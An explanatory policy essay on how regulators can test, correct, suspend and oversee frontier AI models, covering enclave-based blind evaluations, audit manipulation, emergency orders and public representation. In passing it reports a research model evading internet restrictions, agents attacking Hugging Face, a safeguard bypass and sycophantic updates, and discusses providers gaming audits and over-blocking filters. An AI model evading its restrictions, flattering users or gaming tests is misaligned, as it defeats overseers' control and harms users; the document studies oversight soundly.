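Examiners using company-hosted tools log in to a system the developer runs, which can give them de facto white-box access. But every question they ask passes through the company's servers. Some developers offer not to retain customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. When the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model, they used a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

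A regulator could instead run the model on government-secured computers. The company could not then watch the tests or change the model partway through. But the regulator would need expensive hardware and security strong enough to resist a foreign intelligence service. When OpenAI offered the Commission access to a model in 2026, journalists asked how officials would protect it. The Decoder reports that a spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics.

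### A test that hides both the model and the questions

A fourth method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The test runs in five steps:

1. One side starts a computer with an enclave and loads the agreed software.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of that software, and each side checks it.
3. The company uploads its weights and the examiner uploads the test questions, both over encrypted connections.
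4. Each side approves the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, provided that a program confirms they use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to those who are meant to have it, and shuts down.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first use of this method on a company's proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, from a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither tester could see the model's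 weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the replies. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute had used only a public model and public data.

Trask and colleagues, who include staff of Google and AVERI, published no scores. The trial therefore shows that two organizations can run such a test, but it provides no evidence about how safe the model is. It also had several weaknesses:

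- The testers could not inspect all of Google's code, because replacing the proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI accepted this.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source.
- Google's own services signed and verified the proof of which software was running.
- The test used a single chip, while the largest models need many.

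An enclave protects secrets only if the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer don't collude. Here Google was both the cloud company and the company under test, so a regulator investigating Google should insist on a different cloud. The regulator would also need proof that the hidden weights belong to the model the public uses, which an enclave doesn't provide by itself.

The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work. Legal agreements and code review took much more effort, and both sides must approve each new piece of code. The method is therefore best for running a fixed set of secret questions repeatedly, and poorly suited to an investigation in which each answer suggests the next question.

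### Why examiners need secrecy from the company

A company that knows the test questions can fix its answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Meta reportedly did this with its Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to a Reuters investigation of internal documents, carried by Carrier Management (2025), Meta realized that Japanese regulators were using the library as a simple test of how it handled scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people searched for, then ran those searches repeatedly and removed the scams they found. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that this made little difference to the total number of scams. Meta said the removals reflected genuine enforcement.

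Volkswagen had to write software that detected emissions tests from a car's speed and steering. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer probably wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

Very little cheating can be enough. Suppose that an auditor sends a hiring model 400 applications, half from each of two groups, and the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is 0.01 above the permitted limit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, show that the number of answers the company must change is at least the excess gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group:

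0.01 × 200 = 2

The proposed remedy is to hide the real test among decoys. The company answers, say, 4,000 applications and commits to its answers. The auditor then uses an encrypted query to retrieve 400 of them without revealing which. The company can no longer tailor its answers to the exact sample, so it needs a safety margin in case the sample is unfavorable by chance.

If the model accepts about half of each group, chance alone can easily shift the measured gap by 0.08. To be 95% sure of passing, the company would have to falsify about 180 of the 4,000 answers. An auditor who had honest answers to 40 of the retrieved applications, perhaps from using the public service anonymously, would catch the two changes about 18% of the time. With 180 changes, the chance of catching at least one rises above 80%.

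The Commission can address the same problem by requiring a provider to disable logging of the Commission's access, but officials may struggle to confirm that the provider has complied. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests planting marked items in the test data, which could later reveal whether a model was trained on it.

Turning off the logs also conflicts with the advice of Hurel and colleagues, who want someone to log and review evaluators' sessions to prevent theft. A neutral intermediary could keep the log and alert the company if someone tried to copy the weights, without revealing the evaluators' questions. Bucknall and colleagues propose such an intermediary for other reasons too.

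### What the accused company sees, and what patients see

These arrangements include a company and an examiner, but not the people the system has harmed. If the company says an unreliable AI grader exaggerated the epilepsy chatbot's failures, a patients' group can't challenge that claim without seeing the chatbot's replies, and can only trust the regulator to ask the right questions.

European law already lets some outside advisers to an accused company read secret evidence. Under Article 8 of Regulation 2026/1755, an AI provider can ask for the Commission's file after it receives the preliminary findings. The company gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. It can also name a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who normally see the documents in full. These advisers do not get officials' internal papers, and the Commission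 can withhold other documents in exceptional cases.

These outsiders may not show the documents to their client or use them for anything except this case and related ones. If they take a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, they must tell the Commission. The Commission can also make them read the documents on its premises. Within a week of getting access, they can ask for a version of a document that their client may see.

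The rules exist because a company facing a large fine has a right to defend itself. A patients' group has no comparable right under the regulation. It can't insist on a hearing before the Commission drops a case, because Article 6 reserves that right for a downstream provider whose complaint started the proceedings. Citizens can use the EU's general law on access to documents, but it has exceptions for commercial interests and investigations. EU courts have let the Commission presume that its competition files fall under those exceptions, and it would probably argue for the same presumption here.

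Lawmakers could extend Article 8's terms to a public representative. Developers would object that every extra reader increases the risk of a leak, and that a patients' lawyer might want the documents for a lawsuit. The risk of a leak is a good reason to keep the number of readers small. The worry about lawsuits is weaker because the rules already restrict how readers may use the documents. If the terms are strict enough to let the accused company's lawyers read other companies' secrets, they are probably strict enough for a lawyer representing patients. However, the representative should get access before the preliminary findings, because the Commission has already chosen which faults to pursue by the time it issues them.

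### Advocates who already work with secret evidence

American utility cases offer the most practical model. State commissions set electricity prices in proceedings that resemble trials, and consumer advocates who sign a confidentiality agreement can see a utility's confidential contracts and forecasts. The advocates can hire experts, question the company's witnesses, and file both a complete version of their arguments and one with the secrets removed. California's commission also lists which kinds of power-purchasing data are confidential and for how long, often three years. Consumer groups can see this data if they sign an agreement, but companies that trade in the market generally cannot.

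The weakness is that advocates can't fully explain to households why they accepted a settlement. Companies also tend to mark too much as confidential, and a small group may not have time to dispute every page.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides on surveillance requests in secret and usually hears only the government. Since 2015 it has been able to appoint security-cleared outside lawyers, who can argue for privacy and civil liberties. The judges are supposed to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless they decide that an appointment isn't appropriate. They also largely decide what the lawyer sees.

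In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had not appointed an outside lawyer in that case. Even a lawyer who had read the applications might have missed many of the errors, because the contrary evidence was in the FBI's own files. A cleared representative in an AI case would therefore need the right to request both a test report and the records behind it.

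Britain uses "special advocates" in immigration and civil cases where the government relies on secret evidence. These security-cleared lawyers attend the closed hearings and argue for the person excluded from them. Once they have read the secret material, they normally cannot discuss the case with that person without the court's permission, so they may be unable to ask if a meeting or phone call has an innocent explanation. In 2011 most of the special advocates told the government that closed hearings were inherently unfair.

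British judges have partly addressed this. In a 2009 case on restrictions imposed on terrorism suspects, the House of Lords ruled that the government must tell a suspect enough about the allegations for them to give their advocate effective instructions. A similar rule would help with AI. A patients' representative needs to know how people with epilepsy use the chatbot, rather than any one patient's alibi. The representative could interview patients before reading the secret evidence, and afterward ask them approved questions that reveal nothing confidential.

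The utility model seems the best starting point, because most secrets in an AI case are commercial and the model lets advocates take full part in the proceedings. Security clearance makes sense for dangerous details. If everything required it, the few people who already hold clearance would end up speaking for patients.

### One test report in three versions

Suppose the full report on the invented company's March 9 test contains the results, real conversations, technical details and a way around the chatbot's medical safeguards. The regulator could prepare three versions of the report.

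| Part of the report | Regulator | Cleared representative | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plans endorsed, out of 400 | 4 by the old version, 22 by the new | The same | The same |
| Test questions and replies | All of them | All of them, in a supervised room | Ten examples, because developers might train on the rest |
| Real conversations behind 50 of the questions | Text without names | Summaries | The number only |
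| Change in training | The exact formula of the new reward signal | What it rewarded, and how strongly | That training gave more weight to users' approval |
| Wording that defeats the safeguards | In full | That it exists, and how often it works | That it exists |
| Tester's warning | The message, with names | The message, with job titles | That a tester asked for a week's delay and did not get it |
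| Redactions | None beyond users' names | A list with a reason and end date for each | The same list |

The public version is enough to show that the update made the chatbot worse and that someone warned about it, but not to settle a dispute over the evidence. Suppose the company says that its AI grader was wrong about 12 of the 22 replies it marked as dangerous from the new version. That would leave 10 dangerous replies from the new version and 4 from the old one. If the two versions were equally safe, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time, so the company could plausibly argue that the update hadn't affected safety.

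The cleared representative can bring in a neurologist under the same confidentiality terms. If the neurologist reads the 12 disputed replies and judges nine of them dangerous, the count is 19 to 4. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about 3 times in 1,000. The neurologist should also read the old version's four replies and a sample of those the grader passed, since the grader may have missed dangerous replies as well as flagged safe ones. The representative could then tell patients, without quoting any replies, that an independent doctor had checked the count and rejected the company's explanation.

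The end dates would let the regulator add to the public version over time. It could publish the wording that defeated the safeguards once the company has fixed the weakness and the same trick doesn't work on other models. It could publish the reward formula after two years, unless the company shows that doing so would still give rivals an advantage. The users' conversations should stay private.

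## Ordering a correction and checking that it worked

Once a neurologist has counted 19 dangerous replies from the new version of the epilepsy chatbot and 4 from the old one, the regulator has good evidence that the update made the chatbot worse. The regulator then needs a remedy that stops the dangerous advice quickly and keeps as much of the service as possible, and a way to check whether the remedy worked. Companies have sometimes corrected frontier models within days, but they have published little evidence of how well the corrections worked.

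### From a warning to deletion

| Remedy | Speed | Side effects | What the regulator must see to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to users | Hours | The fault continues, and many users ignore the notice | The notice as users see it, and whether they act differently |
| Changed instructions or safeguards | Hours for instructions, days or weeks for a new filter | Some harmless requests fail too | The live settings, and tests with both dangerous and harmless requests |
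| Restricted users or functions | Hours, if the company can tell whom or what to block | Legitimate users lose access | Attempts from blocked and permitted accounts, plus access logs |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day | The update's improvements disappear and older faults come back | Proof of which weights are running, and comparison tests |
| Retraining | Weeks or months | Behavior may change in unrelated areas | Both versions, the changes in training, and a wide range of tests |
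| Suspension | Minutes or hours | Everyone loses the service for a time | Refused requests on every channel, including internal ones |
| Withdrawal | Hours, or months if customers get notice | Businesses must rebuild their products on another model | A list of every customer, cloud platform and internal job, with end dates |
| Deletion | Quick to carry out, but usually at the end of a long case | Nobody can undo it, and evidence disappears | An inventory of copies, backups and derived models, with records of their erasure |

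These speeds assume that the developer cooperates and runs the model on computers it controls. Severe remedies can be fast, since a developer can suspend a service long before it could retrain the model.

A regulator can therefore order a quick remedy to limit the harm while engineers prepare a lasting one. The epilepsy chatbot's developer might add a filter on the same day, so that questions about stopping medicine are answered with advice to call a doctor. The developer could restore the previous version a day later, then retrain the model with less weight on users' thumbs-up clicks. The order should specify when the developer must remove the filter, because the filter would also block some harmless questions.

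Restrictions can last a long time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Fable 5 passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use Fable 5 for their work. The company wants to give them access.

Restrictions can also be hard to see. Anthropic originally designed Fable 5 to give less effective help with building frontier models, without telling the user. Two days after launch, following a public outcry, the company agreed to make this safeguard visible (Willison, 2026). A hidden restriction would make a regulator's test results harder to interpret.

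### OpenAI reverses the GPT-4o update

The fastest well-documented correction of a widely used chatbot involved no regulator. OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Staff monitored early usage and user feedback for two days and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong with the model's behavior. OpenAI gave the model new instructions that night and then returned to the previous version. The episode lasted about five days.

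OpenAI could move this quickly because it still had a working earlier version and didn't have to prove anything to anyone. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat faults in a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials look good, and to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

Reversing the update probably didn't fix the underlying problem. Experts told Fortune that fully addressing sycophancy would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI's account gives no rate of sycophantic replies for either version, so outsiders can't use it to measure how bad the fault was or how much the reversal helped.

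### Why nobody can recall released weights

None of this would have worked if OpenAI had published the model's weights. Weights are files, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. The developer can't change the instructions on those copies, add a filter or switch them off. It usually doesn't know who has the copies, and those people can share them or train the safeguards away. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

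A regulator can still press download sites to remove the model's files, ask cloud companies to stop hosting it, and warn businesses that use it. Most businesses would probably comply. Someone who wants the faulty version will keep it, so the important decision about a dangerous capability is the one made before release.

### What the European Commission can order

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model meet basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can also request that the provider reduce that risk. Although these are called requests, a provider that fails to comply risks the same fine as one that refuses access.

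The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This approach suits a fault the company admits, because its engineers know which repairs are practical. But it lets the company draft its own remedy, so the Commission should insist on a result it can measure. A promise that the chatbot will endorse fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous medical plans is much easier to enforce than a promise to improve its health advice.

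Under the European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755, officials can reopen a closed case if the measures prove ineffective, the provider breaks its commitments, or the systemic risk changes significantly. To show that a measure was ineffective, they need test results from before and after it was applied.

In urgent cases, the same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can order a provider to act at once, and can keep a model off the market. These measures require a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and an apparent breach of the Act, so the evidence can be weaker than for a final decision.

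The regulation sets no maximum length for interim measures, provides no special hearing on them and gives no test for lifting them. A company could ask the EU's courts to suspend an order. It might also argue that the Commission had no authority to give itself the power to order interim measures, because the regulation is based on two articles of the Act that cover evaluations and the procedure for fines. The Commission could defend its orders more easily if each included an end date and clear conditions.

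### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has already used export controls to force a company to pull frontier models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted partners.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own employees.

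Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. The government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 the same day but kept its other models available.

Anthropic argued that the finding did not justify recalling a commercial model. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new classifier (an automated filter) that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

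The government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

The order was a poor fit for the fault, because the government was worried about one way around the safeguards but restricted access by nationality. RUSI concluded that users in allied countries can lose a frontier model overnight. If Anthropic's description of the letter is right, the order also gave no way to tell when the company had done enough. But the government may have known more than it said, and Anthropic had an interest in calling the bypass minor.

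Anthropic acknowledged that the fix, a new classifier, also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found basic biology questions blocked and coding more restricted after the model came back.

If 99% of attempts failed and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few replies that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. A regulator would want to read those replies and to try variations on Amazon's technique that Anthropic hadn't used to train the filter.

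### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House, would set a procedure for such orders. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the California and New York laws do, and defines "imminent" as present or impending. Like those laws, it would not cover the epilepsy chatbot.

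| Stage | Rule in the bill |
|---|---|
| Provisional order | Needs only a preliminary determination of the risk. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lapses after 45 days at most. |
| Hearing | The developer has 10 days to ask for one, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show adequate evidence. |
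| Final order | Needs a written finding with facts and reasons. It lapses after 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding. |
| Lifting the order | The Secretary must lift it once the developer meets the stated conditions or the risk has passed. |
| Court review | A federal court in Washington can review a final order and overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it. |
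| Penalties | Up to $10 million per violation for each day. Willful violators face a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. |

Each order would have to describe the dangerous conduct, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them, and any repair that would remove the risk. It would normally cover modified copies of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. The Secretary's deputy for AI security could also have an independent verifier check whether the largest developers had carried out repairs that an earlier assessment recommended.

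The bill's protection for developers is limited. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims, and the Secretary could choose the person running the hearing. The Fable suspension lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have begun and ended without ordinary court review. Still, Anthropic would have received a written basis for the order and conditions for ending it.

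The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes these orders as the only way federal officials can restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop an administration from using export controls for the same purpose, though it might still use them for a different stated reason.

### Stopping a model inside the company

An emergency order can take effect only as fast as the company can stop the model. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and adopted new rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitoring tools that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run. OpenAI also kept many jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

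The rules failed the next month, when a research model got around its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring worked and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

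In November, OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room. Every research job gets an identity number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room before producing any output for that job. When someone orders a job to stop, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that all requests fail if Control Room itself breaks down, which is the safer way for it to fail. OpenAI uses separate tools to take down public services.

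The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the instruction. Under the August rules, detection and review could take an hour before that. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research program may keep running without the model, so code that an agent has already started might continue. It adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures on how often staff have used the system.

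A regulator could learn more from an unannounced drill. It would pick a running job, plant a warning sign in it and measure the time from the first alert to the last output. It should also check that the correction order reaches copies of the model working for other teams.

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further and ordered companies to delete models, though neither example here involved a frontier model. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose photo-storage app had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had misled customers about the technology and kept photos after people closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete former users' photos and the models it developed with customers' photos. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to delete algorithms built with data that a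 diet app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

The FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, was closer to correcting a fault. The FTC alleged that the chain's facial recognition system had wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to delete the images and the models built from them, and to stop using the technology for security for five years.

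These orders came after Everalbum had closed its app and Rite Aid had stopped using its system, both in 2020. Deletion therefore did little to stop ongoing harm. It mainly served to keep the companies from profiting from data they should not have had, and to warn others.

Deletion of a model is also hard to verify. A company can show officials an empty folder, but a copy may survive in a backup, on an engineer's computer or with a customer. The company may also have used the model to train another one. A signed statement from an executive helps because lying in it is risky, but investigators should check it against storage records and the digital fingerprints of known copies.

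Deleting a faulty frontier model would usually be a mistake while an investigation or lawsuit is open. Storing an encrypted copy under joint control with the regulator would stop the model's use and preserve the evidence.

American policy has since moved away from such strong remedies. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* reports that the FTC still pursues false claims about AI products but has cut back enforcement over what the products can do. The White House has told the agency to review its past orders. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write customer reviews. Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* describes this as uncommon without a petition from the company. Although the agency can later lift a ban, it can't restore a model that a company has deleted.

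### Testing the fix against the faulty version

Suppose that the faulty chatbot endorses 1% of dangerous medical plans and the developer says a new filter has halved the rate. Examiners can check this by putting realistic plans to both versions. The number of tests they need for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the old failure rate and p₂ the new one. The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that if the filter made no difference, the test would wrongly report a change only 5% of the time. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With the rates in the example,

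n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) / 0.000025 ≈ 4,700

So the examiners need about 4,700 independent tests of each version. They would expect about 47 failures from the old version and 23 or 24 from the new one. With only 400 tests of each, they would expect 4 and 2, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Larger improvements are much easier to confirm. If the developer restored the chatbot's earlier version, the failure rate should fall from 5.5% to 1%, and confirming that takes about 240 tests of each version. Rarer faults need more tests, with about 47,000 of each version to confirm a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. Like the simpler bound on a single failure rate, these numbers apply only if the test questions resemble what people really ask.

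The examiners need to be able to run the faulty version on the same test as the corrected one, because a failure rate depends on the test. If the developer measured 1% in March with one set of questions and examiners measure 0.5% in May with another, the May questions may be easier. Running the faulty version also shows whether the test can detect the fault. If the faulty version also passes, the examiners need a better test. Doctors who score the replies should not know which version produced each one.

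Complaints are a useful second check, but they might fall only because news coverage has frightened people away from asking the chatbot about medicine. A sample of real conversations would show whether people are still asking and what replies they get.

The examiners must also look for new faults. Each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial on its own, so the examiners should test the complete system as the public receives it, not just the new filter. Their tests should include harmless questions, other languages and products that other companies have built on the system.

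A fix can reduce a chatbot's dangerous replies and still do harm by making it refuse more harmless questions. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 conversations about medicine involve a dangerous plan, and a new filter halves the share of those 1,000 that get a dangerous reply, from 1% to 0.5%. That prevents five dangerous replies. If the filter also raises the share of harmless questions that the chatbot refuses from 2% to 6%, it turns away almost 4,000 more people. Most of them will lose a few minutes, but a few may have needed an answer urgently.

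Broad testing will also produce false alarms. If examiners run 20 independent checks for new faults at 5% significance and the fix has caused none, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. They should repeat any check that raises an alarm, using fresh questions, before ordering another change.

### Suspending too early or too late

A regulator often has to act before it can run thousands of tests. More people get hurt if it waits and the fault is real, but suspending a service over a false alarm needlessly harms those who depend on it, such as a clinic that built its appointment system on the model or a blind person who uses it to read letters. Some users may also be attached to the version they lose.

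GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in Britain. The study tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law, and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any. It shows that caution can deprive people of access, but it doesn't measure what they lost or what harm the rules prevented. Waiting for a new model is also easier than suddenly losing a service already in use.

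A calculation can help with the choice. Suppose the regulator has only the first reports about the epilepsy chatbot and thinks there is a 50% chance that the fault is real. If it is real, the chatbot causes 10 serious injuries a day. Suspending the chatbot would prevent those injuries but cause 2 a day among people who rely on it. A filter on questions about medicine would prevent 80% of the injuries from the fault but cause 0.2 a day by blocking good advice.

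| Choice | Expected injuries per day |
|---|---|
| Wait | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Suspend | 2 |
| Add the filter | 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 = 1.2 |

The filter is the best choice here. Suspension would do less harm than the filter only if the regulator were more than 90% sure of the fault, and waiting would be best only if the chance of a fault were below 2.5%. The best choice would change if no filter worked, or if the fault could kill thousands of people at once, because even a small chance of such a fault can justify a suspension.

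These numbers are invented, and a real regulator would have to guess most of them in the first few days. It can limit the harm from a wrong guess by keeping a safer model available, exempting critical users and having the order lapse on an early date unless new evidence supports it. Deciding which users are critical is harder, because the regulator may not know who depends on the service until it is unavailable.

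## Giving the public seats and advocates in oversight bodies

Before an emergency, a regulator could ask people whether they depend on a chatbot. If its advisory board included a blind user and a clinic manager, the regulator would have some idea whom to exempt from a suspension. These members would be public representatives, who speak for the people a system affects. The bodies that oversee frontier models have very few such members. Experience in older industries suggests that a seat alone changes little, and that representatives achieve more when they have staff, money and a right to have their questions answered.

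### What makes someone a representative

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of "representation" in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Adapted to AI oversight, these meanings suggest four grounds for claiming to represent people with epilepsy.

| Ground | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The group chose the person to act for it | Members of an epilepsy association elect a delegate |
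| Accountability | The group can question and replace the person | The delegate reports back, and members can elect someone else |
| Resemblance | The person shares the group's experience | A patient who takes the medicine |
| Legal duty | A law requires the person to argue for the group | A public advocate whose statute names patients as the client |

Few people meet all four. A patient whom a company invites onto a panel resembles other patients, but they didn't choose her and can't replace her. An elected delegate may never have had a seizure. Jane Mansbridge argued in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999) that resemblance matters most when a group distrusts the authorities, or when an issue is so new that political parties have no position on it. Medical advice from chatbots is such a new issue, as hardly any candidates have campaigned on how readily a chatbot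 should send people to the hospital.

Expertise meets none of the four conditions. A neurologist on an oversight board may know more about epilepsy than any of her patients, but they didn't elect her and can't remove her. She may not have the illness, and no law requires her to argue for those who do. She also can't determine from her medical knowledge how many needless hospital visits are acceptable to catch one emergency.

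Representatives still need experts, because they can't tell a good test from a bad one without help. The neurologist could also become a representative if a patients' association appointed her and could dismiss her.

### Who sits on the public bodies

| Body | Members | Who chooses them | What it can do | Seats for consumers, workers or patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Board | One from each of the 27 member states | National governments | Advise and coordinate | None |
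| EU Advisory Forum | 174, plus permanent members such as EU agencies | The Commission | Give opinions on request | Some of the 36 that non-profits hold |
| EU scientific panel | 60 | The Commission | Advise and send alerts | None |
| UN scientific panel | 40 | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Publish reports | None |
| Board of Ireland's AI Office | 7 | The Irish government | Oversee the national coordinating authority | None |
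| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 5, with one seat vacant in October 2026 | Existing trustees, in consultation with the company | Elect most of the company's board | None |
| OpenAI Foundation board | 11 | The board itself | Appoint and remove the company's directors | None |
| OpenAI's safety committee | 5 | The Foundation's board | Delay or stop a release | None |

The only body that can directly stop a release has no seats for organizations representing the public. Those organizations have seats on just one body, which gives advice when asked.

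The AI Board's members represent the public indirectly, because they answer to governments that voters can remove. Voters judge those governments on every subject at once, so they can't use an election to object to one decision about a chatbot. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that the Board will now elect its chair for a two-year term.

The Advisory Forum is the AI Act's main channel for outside groups. The European Commission chose its members from more than 700 applicants for two-year terms, renewable once. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members from organizations registered as non-profits, or 21%. ECNL, which defends civil society and has a staff member on the Forum, calls this too little for a body that the Act requires to be balanced. The count is a rough guide to public representation, because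 trade associations can also be non-profits and some of the academic members may argue for the public. It also doesn't separate consumer groups from trade unions.

The Commission finished choosing the Forum's members nine months after applications closed, so the Forum missed the work on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk systems and on the Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. In an April appeal, *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum*, ECNL complained that discussion of the amendments had mostly involved industry.

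On November 16, the Forum adopted its rules and elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial members, and Catarina Nunes Santos of the Portuguese company Starkdata represents commercial ones. Non-commercial members therefore hold one of the two co-chair positions, probably a larger share than they have of the Forum's seats.

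Members also discussed AI companions and AI agents, two topics on which the AI Office may want advice. Such advice could influence general policy on chatbots. But the Forum is required to meet only twice a year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), and it couldn't intervene in a release that a company approves and ships within a week.

National bodies may be no more representative. The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) lists a former senior civil servant as chair of Ireland's AI Office, with a serving official, an accountant, two professors and two data executives. The chair also sits on the board of an umbrella group for charities, but the government did not appoint her to represent that group.

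### Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to hold the company to its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the trust's four members in October as Stubbs, the head of a global health organization, the head of a security think tank, and former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Anthropic says that trustees own no shares in the company, are paid only for their time and service, and are chosen for their expertise.

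Independence from investors is valuable because a trustee with no shares loses nothing if the company delays a profitable release. But the trustees aren't answerable to the public, who cannot choose or remove them. They also aren't fully independent of the company. The fifth seat became vacant in August when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he was lenient as a trustee, but a trustee who might want such a job has a reason to avoid quarrels with the company. A waiting period before trustees can join the company, like the one for senior American bank examiners, would reduce this conflict of interest.

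The trust acts only through the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it can elect and remove directors but cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic says directors appointed by the trust now form a majority, but that majority may not be secure. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors alone and needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control to appoint or remove a fourth.

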